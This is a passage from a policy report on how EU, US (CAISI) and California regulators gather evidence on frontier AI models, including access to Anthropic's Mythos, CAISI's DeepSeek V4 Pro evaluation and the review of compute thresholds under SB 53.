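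In May the Commission said it had been trying for weeks, without success, to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI, by contrast, was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

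In late May, Anthropic offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the AI Office. Anthropic and ENISA then negotiated terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. In June, an American export order cut ENISA off, but some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

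By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version, but would not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the British institute had not received 5.1 either. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

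The British institute, which has no legal power to demand a model, tested Mythos about five months before any EU body is known to have done so. Anthropic's cooperation mattered more than the Commission's legal powers, which did not yet exist in April and were not publicly invoked in September. Article 92 would probably not have settled the matter sooner either. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* questioned whether the Act covered the preview, since Anthropic could have argued that it was still testing the model and had not put it on the EU market. If American law forbids a company to share a model abroad, the threat of a European fine may not change its decision.

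For revising the threshold, ENISA's access is only a partial substitute. ENISA's tests concern cybersecurity, while the AI Office would need results across many fields to compare other models with the most advanced ones. It is also unclear whether ENISA may share its results with the AI Office.

### Staff and contractors

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began. That is roughly one person for each model above the threshold on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and the number of models has almost certainly grown since. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the whole AI Office at about 145 staff. It also cites a researcher's estimate that about 35 of them work on the most powerful models and that this work probably needs more than 150 people. Hiring is slow because AI companies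 pay much more than EU pay scales allow.

The AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), though AP does not say how many will evaluate models. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

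The Commission has hired outsiders for specialised work. In late 2025 it awarded contracts on loss-of-control risks to METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, to the American testing company EquiStamp, and to Epoch AI, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*. The three organisations are to build tools that help officials judge the risk from powerful models. These tools could later help measure what models on either side of a proposed threshold can do.

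The contractors know the field well partly because they work with the companies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. It says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it relies on them for access to unreleased models and internal information. This access sometimes comes with conditions. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to review and approve the text. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's best-known mathematics benchmark, and received most of the problems. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open about this.

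An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if the company never makes a threat. This doesn't show that the contractors' work for the Commission is biased, but the Commission could reduce their dependence by obtaining access itself under Article 92 and appointing them to run the tests. The company could then no longer choose the evaluator or veto the report. The appointed experts would have to meet the same independence requirement as the scientific panel, so the Commission would first have to decide whether a contractor's existing agreements with AI companies disqualify it.

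## CAISI and NIST as government sources of evidence

No US federal agency has the AI Office's power to demand information about general-purpose models. The government's main source of evidence is a small Commerce Department body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests unreleased models only when companies agree. CAISI has published few of its results, and since January 2025 there has been no federal compute threshold that they could help revise.

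### From safety institute to CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the department set up after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would also work with the companies on research into measuring capabilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements. Later that year it published the results of pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it ran with its British counterpart.

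Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. It kept testing models, though many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The department also said the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements had new terms reflecting Lutnick's directions and President Trump's AI action plan.

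All five agreements allow testing before and after release. Developers reportedly also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and some work can take place in classified settings. CAISI has reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations, most of them unpublished. The full terms do not appear to be public either, so outsiders can't tell whether a company must disclose its training compute or can object to a report before publication.

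### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, is one of the few that outsiders can examine. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so CAISI could run V4 Pro on cloud computers without the company's help. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, gives results on nine benchmarks in five fields, with three American models for comparison. The table shows five of the nine results and the combined score.

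| Benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
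| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

A model can do well on a published benchmark because its training data included the questions. CAISI therefore used two tests with unpublished questions: PortBench, which it built, and a set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks that only a few outsiders may have seen. DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to the best American model in science and mathematics but was far behind it on both tests and on the hacking challenges.

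CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The two assessments differ largely because they used different benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. A six-month discrepancy is a serious warning for regulators who rely on results that companies choose to report.

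To combine the scores, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks to estimate model abilities and task difficulties together. It reported the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is within the margin of error.

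The combined score also depends on how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. It weighted the five fields equally and divided each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. If applied to these nine benchmarks alone, the rule would give the hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2 20% of the weight each, because each is the only benchmark in its field. The three mathematics tests would share 20%. DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably have scored closer to the frontier if every benchmark had equal weight. Its hacking score is also less certain than its other scores, since CAISI ran only some of those tasks and estimated the rest statistically.

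CAISI's weighting is reasonable for comparing American and Chinese models across several fields. But a regulator who used the combined score to decide which models trigger legal duties would have to defend the weights, because different weights could change the outcome for a borderline model.

### What such results could show about a compute threshold

The evaluation gives no training compute for any of the models, so it cannot show whether a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP separates stronger models from weaker ones. With compute figures, the eight-month lag could be used to test how well compute predicts capability. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9 in eight months. If compute alone determined capability, a model eight months behind should have used between a third and two-fifths of the leading model's compute.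 If DeepSeek had used only a tenth of the leading model's compute, its model would be much closer to the frontier than expected, and a compute threshold could easily miss it.

One model would still not be enough to choose a threshold. CAISI chose its models to compare the two countries' best systems, not to form a representative sample, so a regulator can learn little from the results about models just below a legal threshold.

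CAISI could provide much of the missing evidence by publishing the scores of all 35 models with their margins of error. Researchers could then match the scores with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's compute. Errors in those estimates would make the results less clear close to a threshold, but would matter much less when comparing models whose compute differs a hundredfold.

The tests would also have to be repeated as new models appear. In September 2025, CAISI found that earlier DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones on both cost and performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Seven months later, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. The two evaluations covered different models, so this isn't a clean trend, but a regulator relying on the first would have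 had outdated information. Item response theory suits repeated testing because it can place models that took different tests on one scale, as long as some tests overlap. CAISI could therefore add harder tasks over time and still compare new models with older ones.

NIST published guidance in 2026 that would help a regulator judge such evidence. Its draft AI 800-2 recommends voluntary practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. According to NIST's summary, a companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, argues that evaluations are more valid when evaluators state the statistical model they use to analyse the results. AI 800-3 also distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its likely accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents.

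GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so even if they are a random sample of advanced science questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. If a regulator decided that a model needed 90% to match the most advanced ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro would pass and GPT-5.4 mini, at 87%, would fail, although the difference could easily be chance. The hacking challenges separate models much better. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 25 points over 285 tasks, with a margin of error below six points for each score.

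Of the tests in the five fields, only those in cybersecurity directly measure a dangerous ability. CAISI's pre-release tests under its agreements focus on national security risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Their results would be better evidence of whether a model below a threshold is dangerous, but they are the hardest to publish safely.

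### No federal threshold to revise

Between 2023 and 2025 the Commerce Department had an explicit duty to keep a compute threshold up to date. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered very large computing clusters. These numbers were provisional, and the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define, and then "update as needed on a regular basis", the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

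The arrangement had a practical advantage over the EU's because developers had to report their safety test results to the department that housed NIST and was responsible for updating the compute threshold. The department could have compared compute with tested capabilities for every model above the threshold. However, like the AI Act, the order set no deadline for an update and relied on reports about models above the threshold.

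The department never completed this work. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, and companies commented on the proposal, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in effect because they did not depend on the reporting requirement. CAISI could still test models, but its parent department no longer had a threshold to revise.

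President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is the nearest federal replacement. It asks developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release. The test for a covered model is its "advanced cyber capabilities" rather than its training compute (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency with cybersecurity expertise, administers the classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

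CAISI has a supporting role at most. Davis Wright Tremaine says assessments under the order may build on CAISI's evaluations. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that NIST is among the agencies that had 60 days to carry out parts of the order. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, but Mondaq suggests that developers may still find it hard to refuse to take part, because refusing could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny.

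Under this order, the government can select models by testing what they can do, which avoids the weaknesses of compute as a proxy. But outsiders cannot check whether a classified cut-off is too high or too low. As with any capability test, developers also cannot know the result when they are planning a training run.

No federal or state law appears to tie a threshold to CAISI's findings. Congress had passed no broad AI law by 4 October 2026, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). California and New York set their own thresholds in their frontier-model laws. California's Department of Technology could cite a published CAISI evaluation as scientific literature when it recommends changes, but it appears to have no right to see an unpublished one. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would create a federal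 framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. CAISI's evidence could matter more under such a framework if Congress included a threshold and a duty to review it.

### Money and control over access

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a single 10^26 FLOP training run would cost seven times that. CAISI's British counterpart has about eight times its budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

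H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and double its funding to $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told the committee that CAISI could use more money, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

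Even with more money, CAISI would depend on companies for access to unreleased models. A company that disliked CAISI's findings could decline to submit its next model, and CAISI could then test that model only after its release. CAISI therefore has the same reason as METR to avoid offending the companies it tests.

The Commerce Department can also restrict the companies' exports. It temporarily restricted Anthropic's in June 2026 after a dispute over the Pentagon's use of the company's models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. There is no sign that the department has used export controls to obtain a model for testing, but a company may hesitate to refuse a voluntary request from a department that can restrict its sales.

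### Directors and the revolving door

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the original institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the job for four days. The White House forced him out after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

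His successor, Chris Fall, came from government and from MITRE, a non-profit that runs federal research centres. He resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has led CAISI on an acting basis since July.

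Federal ethics rules did not require Burns's removal. For a year, they generally keep new officials out of matters involving a former employer if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, but the agency can make exceptions. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute covers financial interests, such as shares an official still owns. Burns could have left decisions about Anthropic's models to a deputy, but that would have been awkward because CAISI had only five main company partners. It is unclear from public accounts whether he was removed to protect CAISI from a conflict of interest or as a political decision about a company in conflict with the administration.

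The rules on leaving government are weaker for work on thresholds. Under federal law, former employees may take jobs at AI companies, but they may never represent anyone before the government on a matter involving specific parties that they worked on personally and substantially. An evaluation of one company's model would probably count as such a matter, but an industry-wide threshold normally would not. Senior officials are also banned for one year from lobbying their former agency on any matter, but even they can advise a new employer behind the scenes.

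For example, a junior CAISI scientist who helped prepare evidence for a federal threshold could join a developer and argue to NIST the following week that the threshold should be higher. A stricter rule would make it harder for CAISI to recruit, because it competes for staff with companies that pay far more. Kratsios wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty", and fewer would do so if they could not easily return to industry.

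### CAISI after the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

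The accord does not make CAISI the external evaluator. It provides for no common government auditor and no common testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Revising a threshold requires comparing results across companies, which nobody will be able to do reliably if each company picks its own evaluator and tests. Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa* reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

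The same day, President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. The next day, NIST updated its topic page on AI, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name does not change the center's measurements, but the speed of the change shows that it has little protection from political direction.

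The more serious concern is who sees and controls CAISI's findings. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties could bring CAISI more influence and money. The report gives no example of an altered finding. But CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, which would make it hard for outsiders to notice a change. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

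CAISI's publications can be accurate and still give a distorted picture. The two DeepSeek evaluations cover a Chinese competitor and include American models as comparisons, while most of CAISI's work on unreleased American models remains unpublished. A state official who relied on CAISI's public reports would learn more about the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models than about the weaknesses of models from the companies that state laws mainly cover.

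Other bodies may now have more say over federal policy. The Super Intelligence Force, a new interagency group led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The group was announced on 4 October, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The President has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks. The council's co-chair, David Sacks, is a technology investor, though he has backed AI executives' warnings about the technology. Either group could recommend a federal threshold or a formal role for CAISI, but neither is required to.

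### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing gives CAISI access to models before release, which the AI Office may not be able to demand. Cooperation can also improve the tests, because a developer's engineers know how to get the best performance from their model, and a company that trusts the testers is more likely to hand over a version without safeguards. If the company feared that any result could be used to impose new duties, it might offer only what the law required. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it finds the work useful. But it may also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator, so its support is weak evidence that CAISI is strict enough.

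The main weakness of voluntary testing as evidence for revising a threshold is that it doesn't cover all developers. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with testing agreements announced by May, and many models near a threshold may come from smaller developers with no agreement. CAISI can test these developers' released models, as it did with DeepSeek's, but it cannot make them disclose their training compute.

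Government purchasing could provide some of the missing data. CAISI has already agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI models before the government buys them. Agencies could ask every seller for a compute figure. CAISI has also agreed to do joint research with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for analysing data without disclosing it. These tools might let CAISI compare companies' confidential compute figures with its own test scores and publish only the overall relationship. Companies would have to agree to take part, and CAISI would have to start publishing again.

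## California's expert report and annual review

California began looking for better evidence in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of academics for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the vetoed bill. The academics' work had more effect on how the state reviews the threshold than on the threshold itself. The Department of Technology must now recommend changes every year, but its recommendations are not binding.

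### The board that SB 1047 would have created

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. It also covered some models that developers made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model.

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute figures every year by regulation. Each regulation would have needed approval from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate: one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with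 expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the other two members.

Members could not have had a financial interest in any company the board regulated. This rule was stricter than the one for the EU's scientific panel because it covered shares. It would also have made the industry seat hard to fill, since an employee of OpenAI or Google could not have taken it. But members would have been less protected from politicians than from companies, because whoever appointed them could have removed them at any time.

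The agency would have had to consider similar federal thresholds, the views of interested groups, and the compute used for covered models that were reasonably likely to cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Like the notifications under the AI Act, this last factor would have provided data only about models above the threshold, and such data can hardly justify lowering it.

Lowering the compute threshold might have made no difference, because the agency could not change the $100 million condition. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to cost $100 million. At those prices, cutting the compute threshold for newly trained models to 10^25 FLOP would have covered no additional models.

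### What the governor found missing

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but he presumably wanted a study of how fast models are improving and what they may soon be able to do. He also argued that small, specialised models might become as dangerous as large ones, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

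Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted rules that kept pace with the technology, but he did not discuss the yearly updates the bill already required. He also did not say how much evidence would be enough.

### Who wrote the expert report

Newsom asked three people to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The California Governor's Office (2024) described the task as a science-based analysis of where frontier models and their capabilities were heading.

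In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out policy principles based on existing research and on the history of tobacco, energy and the internet. For their account of the state of the technology, they relied heavily on the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio. They took no position on any particular bill and did not recommend a specific compute threshold.

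The opening pages list all 23 authors under universities or the Carnegie Endowment but give no financial interests, which leaves out some relevant facts. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had an AI start-up, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, and that she had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047. Percy Liang, a senior adviser to the group, co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services to AI developers.

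These ties don't show that the advice was biased. The 24 outside reviewers of the draft included Bengio and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had both publicly supported SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues' summary of public feedback reports criticism of their arguments but not of their interests. Still, members of the EU's scientific panel have to declare such ties, and California could have asked for the same declarations with very little effort.

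### How the authors handled public comments

The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, so industry sent no more than half. The California Governor's Office (2025) called this "robust public participation". However, the group summarised the responses without naming anyone, in line with the privacy terms of its feedback form.

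Everyone who commented on compute thresholds acknowledged that they had significant flaws. Some considered the thresholds necessary anyway, while others wanted the authors to reject them more firmly. The authors then strengthened their criticism of relying on compute alone. Readers cannot tell whether comments from companies or from academics mainly prompted that change, which matters because a company might prefer a different measure for commercial reasons.

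A few contributors published their comments, so readers can trace some of the changes. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, warned that better algorithms or distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one) could make compute thresholds obsolete. The final version added both points. It also expanded the discussion of openness, as the AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and Meta, had asked. But many other contributors had raised the same subject, so the coalition may have made little difference.

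### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure. The table gives an example of each kind and the main problems they found.

| What is measured | Example | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Small firms can build influential models, and large firms in other industries may only be trying AI out |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Better algorithms make it go out of date, and it doesn't reflect how people use a model |
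| The model itself | Score on a test of hacking ability | The result comes only after development, and it is unclear which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | The figure comes only after release, and developers of open models may not know it |

California's expert report advises legislators, by default, to choose the measure that fits the purpose of the law. It says they should test for a dangerous ability if they want to prevent its misuse, and count users if they worry about a failure that affects millions of people. It advises against ever using compute alone and, like Heim and Koessler, suggests that compute may work best as a first filter. It finds tests and measures of impact more promising for safety policy but not yet fully practical.

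The report also lists three practical considerations: how early a developer can know whether the law applies, how easy the threshold quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. On the last point, it cites a New York City law on hiring software that lets employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. Researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18 and could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law.

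SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It defines a frontier model by compute alone, then uses the developer's revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties. The influence of Bommasani and colleagues is much clearer in the rules for reviewing those definitions.

### What the Department of Technology must consider

SB 53 gives each definition a purpose. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are well resourced. According to the text on the California Department of Technology's website, the Department must take five things into account when it recommends changes:

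- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations on catastrophic risk
- input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can know before training or deployment that the law will apply
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

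The last three closely match the practical considerations that Bommasani and colleagues had raised three months earlier. Two of them favour keeping a compute threshold, because a developer can calculate compute in advance and fairly simply. The third, verification, favours capability tests, at least for released models, because outsiders can repeat a test but can usually only estimate compute.

SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have aimed its threshold at models that pose a significant risk of critical harm. SB 53's threshold depends on whether a model is at the frontier. Proof that an older, weaker model could help someone build a weapon would have been a strong argument for lowering the threshold under SB 1047, but it is a weaker argument under SB 53.

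If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the Department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create tiered national rules for the most advanced models, according to Capitol Releases, but it does not appear to have passed. President Trump's June 2026 order provides for a classified test of hacking ability, which would be hard to copy into state law because developers must be able to apply the law themselves.

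The list of stakeholders does not mention civil society or independent safety researchers, although the word "including" allows for them. Contributors don't have to declare who funds them, so the Department could treat comments from an academic paid by a developer as academic input without knowing about the payment.

### What happens to the recommendations

The Department sends its report to the Legislature, which can ignore it, and changing a definition takes a new law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an early version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the Department's recommendations. California has a fixed yearly date for reviewing its threshold, which the EU lacks, but the European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation.

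The process is slow compared with the technology. For the first review, the Department considers only comments received through its online form before 1 June 2026. The report is due seven months later. If the Legislature passed an ordinary bill in 2027, the new definition would take effect in January 2028. If the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, they would be 9 to 13 times bigger by then than when the consultation closed. A bill passed as an urgent measure, which requires a two-thirds majority, could take effect at once.

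The decision will also fall to a new governor, who takes office on 4 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the Department does not appear to have published a draft or any of the comments it received, so outsiders cannot yet see who took part or what they asked for.

According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Attorney General must also report every year from 1 January 2027 on warnings from employees of AI developers, using anonymised totals. This evidence will arrive too late for the Department's first report, but the Department could use it in its second review. If many warnings concerned models below the threshold, that would be a reason to look at those models more closely.

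SB 53 counts the compute for the original training run plus any later modifications, but it is unclear how this applies when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. If one company trains an open model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and a start-up adds 2 × 10^24, the total is just above the 10^26 threshold, although the start-up used only 2% of the compute. The first review could settle this question, which affects far more companies than the threshold figure itself does.

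An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, points out that Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large Chinese model for customer service if the state counted the compute used to train the original model as well as the fine-tuning. If the state did not count both, companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, could offer models near the frontier with little oversight. The article suggests counting the total compute for the model while narrowing the definition of a frontier developer. This looks sensible, but the Department would need to know how much compute went into the original model, which a company in another country may keep secret.

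### How much proof to demand

Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors made the general case for evidence-based AI policy in *Science* in July 2025. They want policy to draw on scientific understanding and systematic analysis and to speed up the production of evidence, for example through more disclosure by companies. The California report's three leaders and two lead writers were among the 20 authors, so the article is not independent support for the report.

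Rules based on guesswork may burden harmless developers and still miss dangerous ones, which is a good reason to demand evidence. Thresholds are also hard to correct in California, where even a small change needs a new law.

The best-known objection, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), came out a few months before the *Science* article, in reply to earlier calls for evidence-based policy. In it, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is essential but argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They note that tobacco and oil companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. One of the pieces they cite, "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst", came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Casper and his co-authors want regulation to aim first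 at finding and studying the risks.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Bommasani and colleagues cite both papers when they recommend rules that generate evidence, and they too use tobacco and oil as warnings. They also reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, cited the paper by Casper and colleagues in its comments on the California draft.

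The remaining dispute is over what to do while the evidence is missing. Casper and his co-authors have a strong point here, because it is easier to support raising a threshold than lowering it. A company that wants a higher threshold can publish its own compliance costs. Companies also hold much of the evidence for a lower one, such as what a smaller model can do without safeguards, but they have no reason to release it, and the review provisions give the Department no power to demand it.

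But inaction doesn't always suit the companies, because those whose next training run will cross 10^26 must also persuade the Legislature to act if they want to stay exempt. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the annual review as a response to this kind of "scope creep". A high standard of proof therefore protects companies with efficient models below the threshold and works against those about to cross it.

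### One capable model below 10^26

Before California enacted SB 53, there were already several possible examples of capable models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which raises the question of whether a single such model would be enough reason to lower the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues named eight notable frontier models as of March 2025. Three were far below the threshold: DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, Alibaba's QwQ-32B at roughly the same, and Meta's Llama 3.3 at about 6 × 10^24. Only xAI's Grok-3 is publicly estimated to be above it.

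If that list is right, a threshold of 10^26 was already missing much of the frontier that SB 53 is meant to cover. However, the list was offered as an illustration and does not rest on tests comparing the models.

A new case would be a better test. Suppose that in 2027 a company releases a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and reports that it matches the leading models. An independent evaluator should first repeat the tests, since DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's did. Evaluators should then check how unusual the model is. If they tested it along with 39 other models that used between 4 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and found only this one at the frontier, a lower threshold would cover 39 models unnecessarily to catch one. That would be worthwhile only if missing a model were at least 39 times as bad as wrongly covering one.

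If evaluators tested only the model that made the news, the number of models at the frontier could be anywhere from one to 40. If the Department waited for a full count, developers could block a change by withholding information about their models. Casper and his co-authors warn about this situation, and the usual demand for more evidence makes it worse.

The Legislature could deal with this by lowering the threshold only for duties that produce evidence. It could apply the lighter duties that SB 53 places on smaller frontier developers from 4 × 10^25 FLOP and keep the risk-management plans at 10^26. It would also have to require these developers to publish their training compute and test results, which SB 53 does not.

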